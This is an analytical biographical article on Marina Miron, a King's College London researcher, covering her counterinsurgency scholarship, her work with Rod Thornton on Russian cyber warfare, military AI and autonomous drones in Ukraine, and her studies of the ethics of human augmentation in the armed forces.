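# Marina Miron: career and research on Russian military technology

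## Education, posts at King's College London and early work on counterinsurgency

Marina Miron is a strategic studies researcher associated with King's College London. She works mainly on Russian military technology, including uncrewed vehicles and military AI (software for tasks, such as recognising targets, that would otherwise need human judgement). She also studies information warfare and comments in the media on the war in Ukraine.

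Miron's doctorate and first books were about counterinsurgency, a government's or occupier's effort to defeat an armed rebellion by military, political and economic means.

### Education

Miron took a BA in Politics and American Studies and an MA in War and Contemporary Conflict at the University of Nottingham, according to her King's College London biography. She then won a PhD scholarship at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra, which teaches officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. She completed her UNSW doctorate, in military strategy, in February 2019.

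For her doctorate, Miron studied counterinsurgency campaigns in Peru, Turkey and Sri Lanka. Peru fought the Maoist Shining Path, Turkey fought Kurdish insurgents in its south-east, and Sri Lanka fought the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state. Each government fought rebels on its own territory, whereas the United States was fighting abroad in Iraq and Afghanistan, the wars that dominated writing on counterinsurgency at the time.

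### Posts and teaching

Miron's biographies connect her with both departments at King's that study war. The Department of War Studies is a conventional university department in central London, with its own students and research. The Defence Studies Department mostly teaches serving officers at the UK's staff college in Shrivenham. Both departments belong to the School of Security Studies, according to King's College London's *King's continues to share crucial insights on the war in Ukraine* (2024). The Centre for Military Ethics is smaller and researches the moral questions that soldiers face.

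The Centre is the earliest affiliation shown in Miron's biographies. In October 2019 the Colombian publisher of her book *Counterinsurgency Theory and Practice* (2019) listed her as a researcher there. In a speaker's biography that was online in May 2024, CYBERSEC Forum, a European cybersecurity conference, described her as a member of the Centre and an honorary research fellow in Defence Studies. By December 2024 The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, listed her as an honorary researcher at both.

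Sources give different titles for Miron's position in the Department of War Studies. The department's War Studies Podcast introduced her as a postdoctoral researcher in an episode on the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion, which dates it to about February 2023. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, gave the same title in July 2024, as did The National Interest that December. But a King's news page of 26 February 2024 lists her as "Visiting Researcher". A postdoctoral post is usually a paid, fixed-term research job, while a visiting one is usually an unpaid affiliation. She may have held both at once, or the biographies on outside sites may have been out of date. Her biography on King's own site in March 2026 gives no job title, so her current one is unconfirmed.

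Much of Miron's teaching has been for soldiers. According to King's College London, she has taught short courses in strategic studies, intelligence, counterinsurgency and counterterrorism at German Army Headquarters in Strausberg, the Colombian War College in Bogotá, NATO's centre for defence against terrorism in Ankara and the NATO School in Oberammergau. She has also been a supervisor for the Royal College of Defence Studies and for a Cambridge summer course on intelligence. She has worked on several projects commissioned by the UK Ministry of Defence, including one on human augmentation, and has taken part in exercises of the UK's Strategic Command.

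Since 2019 Miron has sat on the editorial board of a Colombian journal of military science that King's calls "Revista Scientífica", presumably *Revista Científica General José María Córdova*, the journal of the Colombian army's cadet academy. The academy's press published both of her 2019 books, and its journal published her main article of that year, in which she listed the academy as a second affiliation beside King's.

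Four collaborators recur in her later publications. Rod Thornton, a Reader (the rank just below professor) in Russian Defence and Security Studies at King's, is her most frequent co-author, chiefly on the Russian armed forces. David Gioe, a historian of intelligence, has worked with her on a British Academy project about how Western countries can counter Russian and Chinese information warfare. M. Ozawa wrote two articles with Gioe and Miron on Russia, the Baltic states and NATO. David Whetham, a military ethicist who directs the Centre for Military Ethics, co-wrote her studies of drones and human augmentation.

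### Three levels of war, two ways to fight rebels

Miron's counterinsurgency work depends on the standard military distinction between three levels of war. The tactical level is the fighting of battles, the operational level is the conduct of campaigns, and the strategic level is the use of force for political aims.

Miron distinguishes between tactics, operations and strategy. When an army tries to clear rebels out of a province, how a platoon searches a village is a tactical matter. Which districts to take first, and how many troops to leave in each, is operational. Whether holding the province brings the government closer to the peace it wants, with losses and spending it is willing to sustain, is strategic. An army can handle the tactical and operational matters well and still lose the war. Miron also separates military strategy, which concerns the armed forces, from grand strategy, which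 draws on all of a state's resources, including diplomacy and economic policy.

Counterinsurgency writers have long disagreed about whom to target. Those who favour an enemy-centric approach see the rebels' military defeat as the government's main task, as Plakoudas explains in *Strategy in Counter Insurgency* (2014). They believe that killing or capturing the insurgents will end the rebellion. Plakoudas's example is one of Miron's doctoral cases, Turkey between 1984 and 1993, when the security forces routinely searched the south-eastern mountains for Kurdish fighters. Those who favour a population-centric approach want to cut off the rebels' support instead. They reason that insurgents lose their food, recruits and information if the government protects and controls the civilians.

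Miron argues in *On irregular wars, insurgencies and how to counter them* (2019) that the two approaches to counterinsurgency are "two sides of the same coin". They have different philosophies, but a government's strategy and politics determine which one it uses, so a debate about their merits should start there rather than in the abstract.

This is sensible advice, but it is more doubtful as a description of how armies behave, and some of the contrary evidence is in her own book of the same year. There she discusses John Nagl, a US Army officer who compared the British in Malaya with the Americans in Vietnam. Nagl concluded that the US Army kept trying to annihilate the enemy in Vietnam because its organisational culture stopped it from learning anything else. If he is right, an army's habits can determine its approach before its commanders consider strategy. Miron objects to the comparison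 because the insurgents in Malaya, unlike those in Vietnam, were few and had little support at home or abroad, but her objection doesn't address the point about habit.

### A Spanish marquess on rebellion

Miron's *Counterinsurgency Theory and Practice from Early Renaissance to Present Day* (2019), a peer-reviewed book of 92 pages, is the sequel to *Counterinsurgency Operations in the 21st Century* (2019), on the US Army in Iraq. Despite the title, the first text she treats at any length is from 1727. The last is FM 3-24, *Counterinsurgency*, the field manual that the US Army and Marine Corps issued in 2006 as violence in Iraq escalated. She argues that the manual's writers recycled old ideas, misread the books they took them from, and stayed at the operational level when the hard questions were strategic.

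The 1727 text is *Reflexiones Militares* by the third Marquess of Santa Cruz de Marcenado, a Spanish officer. As she reads it, his advice follows the course of a rebellion. Before it breaks out, the ruler should try to win over the discontented, partly by looking after their economic welfare. If that is not enough, he can move restless groups to other parts of the country, disarm suspects, or enlist likely rebels in the army, which also removes them from villages they might have incited to revolt. He should arrest the leaders only when there is no hope of conciliation.

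Once the revolt has begun, the ruler's priority is to keep it from spreading to other provinces. He should capture some of the insurgents and punish them in public to deter everyone else. If he is too weak for this, he should force negotiations to gain time and use deception to hide his weakness. He should fight only when he has exhausted peaceful means and is sure of winning.

Miron sees this as an early form of the "hearts and minds" approach that Robert Thompson, a British official in Malaya, set out in 1966. She classes it as grand strategy because Santa Cruz combines military and diplomatic means and assumes that a government should be benevolent, though she acknowledges that most of his recommendations are operational.

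The parallel with Thompson is fair on the rule of law and humane treatment, but Miron's description of the marquess's suggestions as "lenient" is harder to accept. Moving people out of their home district is coercion, even when a ruler does it politely. When David Galula, a French officer of the 1950s, proposes forced resettlement, Miron calls it population control and warns against seeing him as a "hearts and minds" thinker. She gives the same measure a kinder label when the marquess suggests it in 1727. The overlap still helps her larger case, since it is difficult to find a writer in the book who belongs wholly to one school.

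### The same methods, again and again

The clearest example is the French campaign in Algeria. Marshal Thomas-Robert Bugeaud, who fought there in the 1830s and 1840s, had no enemy capital to capture, so he sent fast columns on *razzias*, raids that destroyed crops and villages. He also used the *Bureaux Arabes*, offices whose staff listened to grievances, gathered intelligence, rewarded friendly tribes and punished the rebels' supporters. Miron judges that the raids came first but depended on what the offices' staff learned.

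Two later French marshals, Joseph Galliéni and Hubert Lyautey, reversed this emphasis in Tonkin (northern Vietnam) and Madagascar. In their "oil-spot" method, the army divided a region into sectors and built strong outposts in each. Mobile columns from the outposts hunted insurgents while the army built roads, brought in trade and recruited local men into armed units. When one sector was quiet, the army moved on to the next, and government control spread like oil on cloth. But in Morocco Lyautey went back to the *razzia*, and in 1925, during the Rif rebellion, he asked for poison gas to use against people who had once collaborated with him.

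A single commander could go from one approach to the other and back, which is about the best evidence in the book that they are not rival doctrines.

Miron most admires two of these writers, Mao Zedong and the British general Charles Callwell. In *Small Wars* (1896) Callwell defended burning villages, which has made him unpopular with modern readers. But he also sorted campaigns by their purpose (conquest, pacification or punishment) and by the type of enemy, and made the choice of method depend on both. He set a limit to destruction because the aim was "a lasting peace", so a commander should overawe the enemy without exasperating him. Miron thinks most of the other writers lack this line of reasoning from the political goal down to the raid.

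Mao set out a theory of how rebels win. They begin on the defensive, dependent on the population for survival. A stalemate follows in which they build bases and a rival government. In the last phase, they have become a regular army and can beat the state's forces in open battle. Galula adapted the oil spot method to stop rebels before they have an army. Troops clear an area of insurgents, then hold it to keep them out while building a new political organisation there through elections, local officials and self-defence units. They then move to the next area. Galula described revolutionary war as 20 per cent military and 80 per cent political.

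### The case against FM 3-24

"Clear, hold, build" is also the core of FM 3-24. General David Petraeus, who oversaw the work with General James Mattis, singled out Galula's book in the manual's preface as perhaps the most important influence. Miron objects that the manual's writers read Galula as if he had written for them. She calls this a "textualist" reading, one that takes an old text at face value, as though it contained universal truths regardless of the circumstances in which it was written.

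In Miron's account, Galula went to Algeria as a captain in 1956 and stayed on the margins of the French army. His book came out in English in 1964 but in French only in 2008. The men who shaped French practice were harsher, among them Colonel Roger Trinquier, who accepted torture in interrogation. Trinquier's grids, identity cards and checkpoints have close counterparts in the manual, but it does not name him. On this account, American readers therefore got a relatively humane theory from a brutal war that France lost.

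Miron is persuasive on Galula's rank and the book's late French edition. Other parts of her argument are weaker. She writes that his theory had almost no effect on French operations in Algeria, but also repeats the historian Gian Gentile's complaint that it did not work there. If hardly anyone applied the theory, it can't have failed a serious test. She follows the historian Douglas Porch in saying that Galula saw no problem with torture, and a few pages later cites another historian, Bruno Reis, for the view that Galula was less inclined to it than Trinquier. She notes that the two historians disagree.

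Her practical objections don't depend on what Galula believed:

- France governed Algeria and could decide what to build there. A foreign army in Iraq or Afghanistan may control a district without any legal right to govern it, so what it should build, and for whom, is unclear.
- Galula divided civilians into a minority for the rebels, a minority against them and a neutral majority who might be won over. In Iraq, people judged the government largely by whether Sunnis or Shia ran it, and good services would not change that.
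- The manual's recommended strength is at least 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents. A city of five million would need 100,000. In Iraq the coalition fell short of the ratio even with Iraqi forces in the count.
- Holding ground takes troops who stay. After Operation Panther's Claw in Helmand in 2009, British and NATO forces went back to their bases and the Taliban returned to the cleared areas.

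The British carried methods from one war into another before the Americans did. In Northern Ireland, they at first relied on tactics they had used against insurgents in Aden, as Chin points out in the journal *ReOrient*. Chin cites an article by Thornton, who later became Miron's co-author.

The complaint about context is in some tension with the claim that the same ideas recur everywhere. If thinkers in Spain, France, Britain and China kept arriving at similar methods, perhaps those methods do transfer between contexts. Miron's answer, as far as one can reconstruct it, is that techniques can be transferred without their success, which depends on what the government wants and how much it is willing to sacrifice. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Mack, who argued in 1975 that strong states lose small wars when their political will gives out because, unlike the insurgents, they are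 not fighting for survival.

### What can be said for the manual

The manual's reputation rests largely on the "Surge" of 2007, when the United States sent tens of thousands of extra troops to Iraq and made protecting the population their priority. Violence fell late that year. E-International Relations' *Beyond Thompson and Malaya* records the resulting claim that Petraeus's use of classic counterinsurgency tactics "put the war on the path to success". It also records Gentile's reply that enlightened generals who rescue failing wars are a myth and that the strategic, political and social setting mattered most. Miron agrees with Gentile. The drop in violence doesn't show who is right, because the new doctrine arrived with the extra troops and many Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda in the same period.

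Miron credits the manual with many valuable insights for commanders and with making armies take irregular opponents seriously. She objects to its influence more than its content, and above all to the habit of applying it everywhere.

A defender could also argue that FM 3-24 is a field manual for people running campaigns, and that FM 3-24 itself states that military efforts work only as part of a comprehensive strategy using all of a state's means. Miron replies that policymakers must design such a strategy. She adopts Gentile's phrase "strategy of tactics" for the result, in which an operational handbook ends up supplying the political aim. This is a better criticism than the charge of neglecting strategy, which applies to nearly every other manual too. It also moves much of the blame from the officers who wrote the manual to the politicians who treated it as a plan.

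As a remedy, she proposes studying governments that won. In the conclusion she names Oman, Colombia, Peru, Turkey and Sri Lanka as successes that scholars have largely neglected, and the last three are her doctoral cases. Peru relied on military force for years before courting the rural population under President Alberto Fujimori, while Sri Lanka's army destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

The Strategy Bridge's *Opposite Sides of the COIN*, which compares the Tigers with the Algerian rebels who fought France, judges an insurgency's success by whether it achieves its original political goals. The Algerians won independence but the Tigers never got a state, so by this measure Sri Lanka is clearly a government victory. Turkey is harder to classify. Miron dates its success to 1984–1999, ending in the year Turkey captured the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, but the insurgents took up arms again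 in 2004. She notes in a footnote to Colombia's entry that fighting continued there after the 2016 peace accord. Turkey's entry has no such footnote, though it would need one by Callwell's test of a lasting peace.

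## Russian cyber warfare, military AI and the lessons of Ukraine

Miron's strongest objection to the American counterinsurgency manual was that politicians let tactics replace strategy. In 2020 she and Rod Thornton made a related objection about artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that Western armed forces wanted AI for better weapons and surveillance, while the Russian military hoped to use it to defeat a whole state without a battle.

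Thornton and Miron first published the argument in *Towards the 'Third Revolution in Military Affairs'* (2020), an article in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. They restated it three months later in a blog post, *The advent of the 'third revolution in military affairs'* (2020).

### The argument of 2020

A revolution in military affairs is a change, usually in technology, that transforms the way states fight. The idea comes from Soviet military science. As Puranen and Kukkola (2025) explain in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Soviet scholars used it to forecast how the character of war would change. They counted three revolutions: mechanisation, nuclear weapons and information technology. The Russian thinkers whom Thornton and Miron describe instead count gunpowder as the first, nuclear weapons as the second and AI-enabled cyber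 warfare as the third. By the Soviet count, AI-enabled cyber attacks might be only a late stage of the information revolution.

In AI-enabled cyber warfare, software takes over part of the hackers' work, such as finding weak points in a network, so that attacks can come faster and in greater numbers. The case for calling this a revolution has four premises:

1. Major powers are unlikely to fight each other on battlefields. They will attack the functioning of each other's societies, perhaps over many years, until a government loses control.
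2. The Russian military ranks information above force. Its chief, General Valeri Gerasimov, called the study of "information actions" the "most important task of military science", and in Russian usage a cyber attack is an information action.
3. AI could make such attacks far more destructive. Two analysts attached to the Russian military wrote that it offers "limitless cyber opportunities", and that large-scale instability is now the main means of destroying an enemy.
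4. Western militaries expect AI to help at the tactical and operational levels, in weapons, command systems and reconnaissance. Thornton and Miron think that Russian and Chinese officers aim higher because their governments and armed forces are more closely fused.

Thornton and Miron conclude that the UK could face an attack meant to cause its collapse, and that it could not easily deter one. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to hit back. To threaten a cyber reply, the UK would have to show that it had the means, and Russia and China have spent years preparing for such a reply. Before replying with military force, the UK would have to be certain who was responsible, and its forces would have to get past the formidable defences around both countries' borders. The remaining option is deterrence by denial, in which a state becomes so resilient that an attack is not worth trying. The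 UK would need back-up systems on a huge scale and perhaps "severe restrictions on civil liberties", which they admit may be impossible in a democracy. They also admit that the threat was still theoretical, which makes such measures harder to justify.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the quotation from Gerasimov doesn't quite support that premise. He was ranking subjects for military scientists to study, and a general may want more study of something because his forces are bad at it.

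Russian military journals give better support. Puranen and Kukkola, who surveyed them from 2014 to 2024, found that before 2022 some writers expected information superiority to decide future wars, and some thought information weapons could have effects like those of nuclear weapons. In 2021 a Russian general, Burenok, wrote in the General Staff's journal that AI could change "the whole essence of power confrontation between states", according to a NATO Defense College review of his article. But Puranen and Kukkola warn that such debates are an imperfect guide to what the armed forces do. Throughout the 2010s the Russian military kept developing weapons for limited high-tech wars and for nuclear deterrence. The 2020 article is therefore more reliable on what Russian theorists hoped for than on what the military was preparing to do.

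The contrast with the West is even weaker. Chatham House (2021), a London think tank, reported that Russian strategists expected AI to help with reconnaissance, electronic warfare and artillery as well as cyber and information operations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged Russian thinking about AI consistent with that of other major powers.

### Cyber attacks in the war on Ukraine

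Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 cast doubt on the argument. Russia had already been attacking Ukraine in cyberspace, and if such attacks could bring down a government from within, it would have had less need to invade. The invasion doesn't strictly contradict the first premise, which concerns wars between major powers.

Cyber attacks also achieved little once the army had crossed the border. Jon Bateman, in a December 2022 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that they gave the invasion modest help at the start and did negligible damage afterwards. Physical strikes did orders of magnitude more damage. Sherman recalls in the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025) that many people in Washington had expected a cyber "kill strike" that would plunge Ukraine into darkness. It never came, and Ukrainian and NATO defences mostly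 held, although he still regards Russia as a serious cyber threat.

The finding most relevant to the 2020 thesis comes from *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach* (Wilde, 2024). Thornton and Miron had in mind countervalue attacks, which target a society rather than its armed forces. Wilde found such attacks less decisive, and their victims more resilient, than people had feared. People who endure missile strikes without turning on their government are unlikely to turn on it because a bank's website is down. Wilde compares these attacks with states' earlier failed attempts to punish populations into submission.

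In their own assessment, the article *The Use of Cyber Tools by the Russian Military* (2024), Miron and Thornton adopt a Russian distinction between cyber-technical and cyber-psychological operations. Taking a bank offline would be cyber-technical, while sending its customers a false message that their savings are gone would be cyber-psychological. Customers are more likely to believe the message while the bank is offline. *Russian cyber and information warfare in practice* (Giles, 2023) also describes how Russian concepts combine technical and psychological work. A companion chapter to Miron and Thornton's article, *Russian Cyber Operations Against Ukraine in the 2022 War* (2024), examines how effective the operations were and what NATO can learn.

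In the article's abstract, Miron and Thornton call cyber operations a "strategic force-multiplier", something that makes other forces more effective. They ask how Russia might use information warfare against NATO as part of a major armed conflict. This is a shift from 2020, when they expected cyber attacks to replace the battlefield.

Their warning to NATO is about what it can infer from Ukraine. The abstract does not assess how strong Russia's cyber forces are, because Russia may be saving its best tools for a war with NATO. That is possible, and Bateman also considers Russian restraint as an explanation. But hardly anything in Ukraine could count against it, since Russia's attacks would look weak whether it was holding back or had nothing better. Secret tools also become less useful as software makers fix the flaws they exploit, and a government in a long and costly war has good reason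 to use whatever might help. NATO can prudently plan for hidden tools, but their absence from Ukraine is not evidence that they exist.

These assessments mostly date from the first two years of the war and cover cyber attacks in general. They don't show how much AI would add, which was the point of the third premise.

Attacks on NATO members have continued. In July 2026 the UK and the European Union imposed sanctions over cyberattacks on Poland that they attributed to Russian actors (Kyiv Post, 2026). The United States urged operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their defences, and a joint warning with European partners named Center 16, a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Miron classes such attacks as sub-threshold activity, meaning hostile action too limited to provoke open war. They are closer than the invasion of Ukraine to the slow weakening from within that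 she and Thornton described in 2020, though no government has lost control.

### What the Russian military uses AI for

Most of the evidence on Russian military AI is from the battlefield. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published two detailed reports in 2026. Its *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes an effort of some two decades to build one automated system linking sensors, commanders and weapons. Russia never got a complete version to its front-line units. The state-owned institutes in charge were good at missiles but poor at software, and they still used paper questionnaires to find out what users needed.

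Under the pressure of war, developers moved to small programs for specific tasks. One of these, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and cuts the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes.

The Russian military rates its AI on a nine-step scale of technology readiness, on which 9 means a system is proven in use. Software for images and sound scores 6 to 9, but software for text scores only 1 to 3. The low score for text seems to count against the 2020 thesis, since a campaign to destabilise a society depends heavily on language. It may matter less than it appears, because the score concerns military command systems. Russian developers also adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Mistral from France and Qwen from China.

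CNAS (2023) found that the Russian Ministry of Defence treated AI as a decision aid and a means of managing uncrewed vehicles, with a human in the loop. CSIS analysts also report that commanders keep formal authority for decisions.

These findings don't refute Thornton and Miron on cyber warfare, because the CSIS analysts set out to study other uses of AI, in command systems and drones. They read military journals and official statements and followed more than 150 channels on the messaging service Telegram, where engineers and volunteers discuss their work but FSB hackers are unlikely to discuss theirs.

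The CSIS evidence counts against Thornton and Miron's claim that the Russian military saw AI's greatest use at the strategic level. By 2026 its clearest results with AI were tactical, the level they had said Western forces were focusing on. A senior officer in Russia's drone forces told an interviewer that uncrewed aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of all fire missions. Since 2025 the military has also been collecting drone video and strike results to train its AI models. Puranen and Kukkola think the war has turned Russian military thought back towards winning large conventional wars, at least for now. Thornton and Miron's claim may have been a fair summary of Russian theory in 2020, but it poorly describes how Russia has used AI since then.

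Miron's own work has moved in the same direction. In 2025 she published *Integration of Military AI in Russia*, a 42-page chapter in a volume from the National Assembly Futures Institute in Seoul. In 2020 she had treated AI and cyber warfare as a single subject, but her King's College London biography groups military AI with remotely piloted and autonomous systems and lists her work on cyberspace separately.

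### Remote control, guidance and autonomy

People use "AI drone" for machines that need very different amounts of human help. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is a useful example because it needs the least help.

Russia's V2U drone cannot be steered remotely by a pilot watching its video. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need, but did find a computer powerful enough to run AI software. In drones with automated guidance, a person picks the target, such as a lorry, and the software tracks it and steers towards it even if jamming cuts the link. The V2U apparently picks the target as well. It also flies in groups whose members recognise one another by visual markings. Bondar (2026) sets out this evidence in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* and concludes that Russia has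 "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and has kept deploying it despite civilian casualties.

The missing radio parts are good evidence that no pilot controls the drone, but they show less about how well it chooses targets. A drone that dives at the first lorry-shaped object on its route is autonomous in that it has no pilot's radio link to jam, though it may be unable to tell an army lorry from a farmer's.

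Ten months earlier, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, had been more cautious. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale by early June 2025. It did describe a Russian drone very like the V2U, with a three-kilogram warhead and no operator to approve the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

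Most of the other "AI drones" of the time had automated guidance, and it often worked badly. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Both armies put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which a pilot controls remotely through a long cable that jamming does not affect. These drones were the most successful answer to jamming in 2024.

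The two think tanks disagree less than their headlines suggest. The Institute for the Study of War asked whether AI drones were in mass use, while Bondar asked whether any fully autonomous drone had reached the battlefield. Even in 2026, Bondar credits Russia only with "functional independence at the tactical edge", meaning that drones can finish a mission alone but people still command the force.

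### Adaptation, satellites and mass

In 2020 Miron and Thornton expected major powers to keep away from traditional battlefields. Their 2024 chapter, *Russian Military Adaptations in the Ukraine Conflict*, instead opens with "the growing threat of major inter-state warfare". It appeared in *Russia's war against Ukraine*, a volume that Forsström (2024) edited for Finland's National Defence University.

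The chapter starts from multi-domain operations, a concept that NATO has adopted. The aim is to coordinate action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that it achieves more than separate actions would. For example, hackers might disable a radar just as aircraft approach it. Miron and Thornton argue that such operations make war at the operational level more complex, and that perhaps the biggest difficulty is fitting new technology into the way forces already work.

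Russia's record supports the view that adapting during a war is difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that Russia's prewar choices had left it poorly prepared for the war it ended up fighting. It was short of soldiers for most of 2022, and its first adaptations worked poorly.

Analysts disagree about how well Russia adapts now. Bondar describes a productive pattern in which volunteers build drones in garages and the state then pays for mass production of those that work. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought the Kremlin's growing control over the volunteers might slow them down.

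Thornton and Miron wrote two papers on space, *Russian Military Space-related Capabilities* (2024), for the Freeman Air and Space Institute at King's. The subtitle describes counterspace weapons, which are weapons against satellites, as having a "vital deterrence role" for Russia. The general reasoning is that NATO forces rely on satellites for navigation, communications and warning of missile launches, so Russia can threaten to take away much of their advantage without matching their aircraft or ships. A threat to jam a satellite's signals is more believable than a threat to destroy it with a missile, because jamming leaves no debris to endanger Russia's own satellites.

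In 2025 Miron and Thornton wrote a further chapter for the Finnish university, *Re-shaping Assumptions about Modern Conflict*, on mass versus technology in Ukraine, or whether numbers of soldiers, shells and vehicles count for more than the quality of a smaller force. Connolly (2026) writes in *Red Star Rising* that Russia has so far relied on numbers. He finds that Russian industry is rebuilding the quantity of everything from nuclear forces and ships to armour and artillery without transforming the quality.

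Drones are hard to classify as either advanced technology or simple, mass-produced weapons. Fibre-optic drones use wire guidance, which is decades old, and they gave Ukraine new problems largely because they were simple enough to make in quantity. Russia's planners aim to make about 130,000 uncrewed aircraft a year by 2030. The more advanced models also depend on mass production, much of it abroad. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related parts investigators recovered from Russian drones came from American companies, and most were ordinary commercial electronics.

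## Studies of human augmentation and public attitudes to drones

Two of Miron's studies, both co-authored with David Whetham, are about people's views of military technology and have little to do with Russia. For one, the researchers asked serving military personnel about the ethics of human augmentation. The other is about how the public sees drones. Both are part of her work in military ethics, which her King's College London biography lists among her research interests.

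### Nine principles for human augmentation

*Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025) defines human augmentation as the use of science or technology to raise a person's performance beyond normal human physical or psychological capabilities. The change can be temporary, as with a drug that keeps a pilot awake, or permanent, as with some implants.

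Whether something counts as augmentation depends on what counts as normal. Glasses that give a short-sighted soldier ordinary sight are not augmentation, but an implant that let her see in the dark would be. Stimulants are harder to classify. A pilot who takes one after 20 hours awake may only regain the alertness she would have had after a night's sleep, so whether the drug augments her depends on whether "normal" means a rested pilot or a tired one. Researchers disagree about such cases. *Enhancing Soldiers for Future Warfare* (2025) surveyed international experts, partly to find out which features make people call something an enhancement.

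In earlier work, Miron and her colleagues had proposed nine ethical principles for augmentation in defence: necessity, informed consent, human dignity, privacy, equity, international law, transparency and accountability (counted as one), ongoing review, and broader social impact. In the 2025 study, they examined how important and how appropriate serving personnel thought these principles were. The two ratings can differ, since a sergeant might think informed consent very important but find a rule copied from a civilian hospital inappropriate for a unit under fire.

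The team held nine focus groups and ran a web-based survey, with 43 participants, among serving military personnel. Using both methods can show how highly people rate a principle and what they take it to mean. Miron and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their ratings, and whether the ratings varied with experience and social background. They also considered the development, adoption and implementation stages of a technology. Privacy, for example, may matter more when a whole regiment has to wear a sensor than when engineers are testing it on themselves.

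Miron and colleagues concluded that the principles could together support a thorough ethical analysis, and they suggested several refinements. The study is better evidence about how to word and apply the principles than about how many soldiers agree with them.

### A drug to keep a pilot awake

The principles are easier to judge with a case in view. The one below is an illustration and not part of the study.

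A military transport pilot has been awake for 20 hours, and her commander wants her to fly another long leg. The squadron's doctor can give her modafinil, a prescription drug for narcolepsy that also keeps healthy people awake.

Necessity comes first, because the drug isn't needed if another crew can fly or the cargo can wait. In workshops for *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (2022), an earlier study that Sattler and Whetham worked on, staff officers discussed a similar case and strongly endorsed a rule that an enhancement must be reasonably necessary for a legitimate military objective. The drug may fail this test even when the flight is necessary. If the air force is always short of rested pilots because it employs too few, the drug is making up for a staffing decision.

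Consent is the hardest part, because the pilot may not be free to refuse the drug even if the doctor has explained what it does and what its side effects are. If her commander orders her to take the pill, she has not consented. Even without an order, she may feel she has no choice, because if she refuses, she could lose the flight or a promotion, or a more tired colleague could have to fly in her place. In *Can a soldier say no to an enhancing intervention?*, Latheef and Henschke consider how the purpose and context of such technologies could undermine a soldier's ability to refuse them.

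One reply is that soldiers give up much of their freedom when they enlist, and that a force that can order someone into gunfire can surely order her to take a pill. *Principles into Practice*, a text on AI and military ethics, accepts that enlisting means having less control over one's own life, but holds that some interventions, such as involuntary medical experiments, remain off limits and that commanders should use the least restrictive means available. In the pilot's case, that would mean offering a delay or a nap first, then a voluntary drug, and only then considering an order.

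Even a well-meaning commander may have to ground a pilot who refuses the drug, since she isn't safe to fly after 20 hours awake. Grounding her would be right, but it would still feel like a penalty and put pressure on the next pilot he asks. The air force could reduce that pressure by ruling in advance that pilots grounded for tiredness lose no pay or seniority. Heames (2021), in a thesis on consent to such drugs in the military, argues generally for settling policy while there is time to deliberate.

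None of the nine principles is specifically about safety or reversibility, which is surprising in a list about changing people's bodies. A user would have to consider them under necessity (is the benefit worth the risk?), informed consent and ongoing review. The Hybrid Framework, an American set of rules that the staff officers discussed in the 2022 workshops, has a separate rule that benefits must outweigh risks, which the officers also strongly endorsed. A separate rule has some merit, because a drug could be necessary for a mission and still be too dangerous to give.

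Modafinil is easier to reverse than an implant because a dose wears off within a day or so, but its effects on the pilot and squadron may last longer than the dose. The pilot still needs the sleep she missed, and a squadron that gets through one bad week on stimulants may start to plan its rosters around them. Applying the principle of ongoing review should reveal these effects, provided that someone keeps records of doses, sleep and accidents.

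Accident investigators need to know who had taken the drug, so accountability favours keeping full records. But a promotion board could use those records to see who had refused. The air force could have its doctors hold the data and release it only to investigators, though the doctors are officers themselves. Medical staff in the 2022 workshops wanted to be "gatekeepers" for enhancements. *Moral Issues in Soldier Enhancement* draws on six focus groups with 28 Dutch military physicians, who worried about depending on the armed forces while having duties to both patient and mission.

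The remaining principles are less troublesome in this case. Equity would require that pilots who can't take the drug for medical reasons don't lose their careers over it, and broader social impact includes those who leave the service with a drug habit. Modafinil does little harm to dignity because the pilot still controls her own mind, but the staff officers called implants that would let someone else remotely manipulate a soldier's senses or thoughts a serious breach of dignity. International law would matter more if the drug were given to an enemy. The officers also discussed using the hormone oxytocin to make people more trusting under interrogation, and a prisoner is even less able to refuse than a pilot.

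The principles are a good checklist of questions about records and grounding, but they don't settle the case because they don't establish which one should take priority when two conflict. The study of Dutch physicians similarly found that dealing with these responsibilities takes skill that goes "beyond abstract rules or moral principles". A defender of the nine principles could answer that nobody meant them to replace judgement, and that a tired commander is more likely to remember the pilot's privacy if it is on a list. That seems right, but it means that training the people who use the list matters at least as much as its wording.

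### What 43 people can show

Miron and colleagues describe their study as exploratory in its title, which fits its small sample of 43 participants. If half of them had rated a principle as essential, the true share in the armed forces could easily be anywhere between 35 and 65 per cent, even if the sample were random. Comparisons within the sample are even less reliable. Two equal groups, divided by length of service for example, would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A survey of this size would probably miss a smaller real difference.

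The 2022 study surveyed 332 officers, which reduced the margin of error from about 15 percentage points to about five. But it covered staff officers, and lower-ranking personnel are more likely to be told to take a drug than to decide who gets it.

The focus groups don't need to be large in the same way. If one medic explains why a consent form is useless on a night operation, that is a good objection whether or not most medics share it. But a corporal may not contradict a major in the same room, and how much this matters depends on how the organisers mix the ranks.

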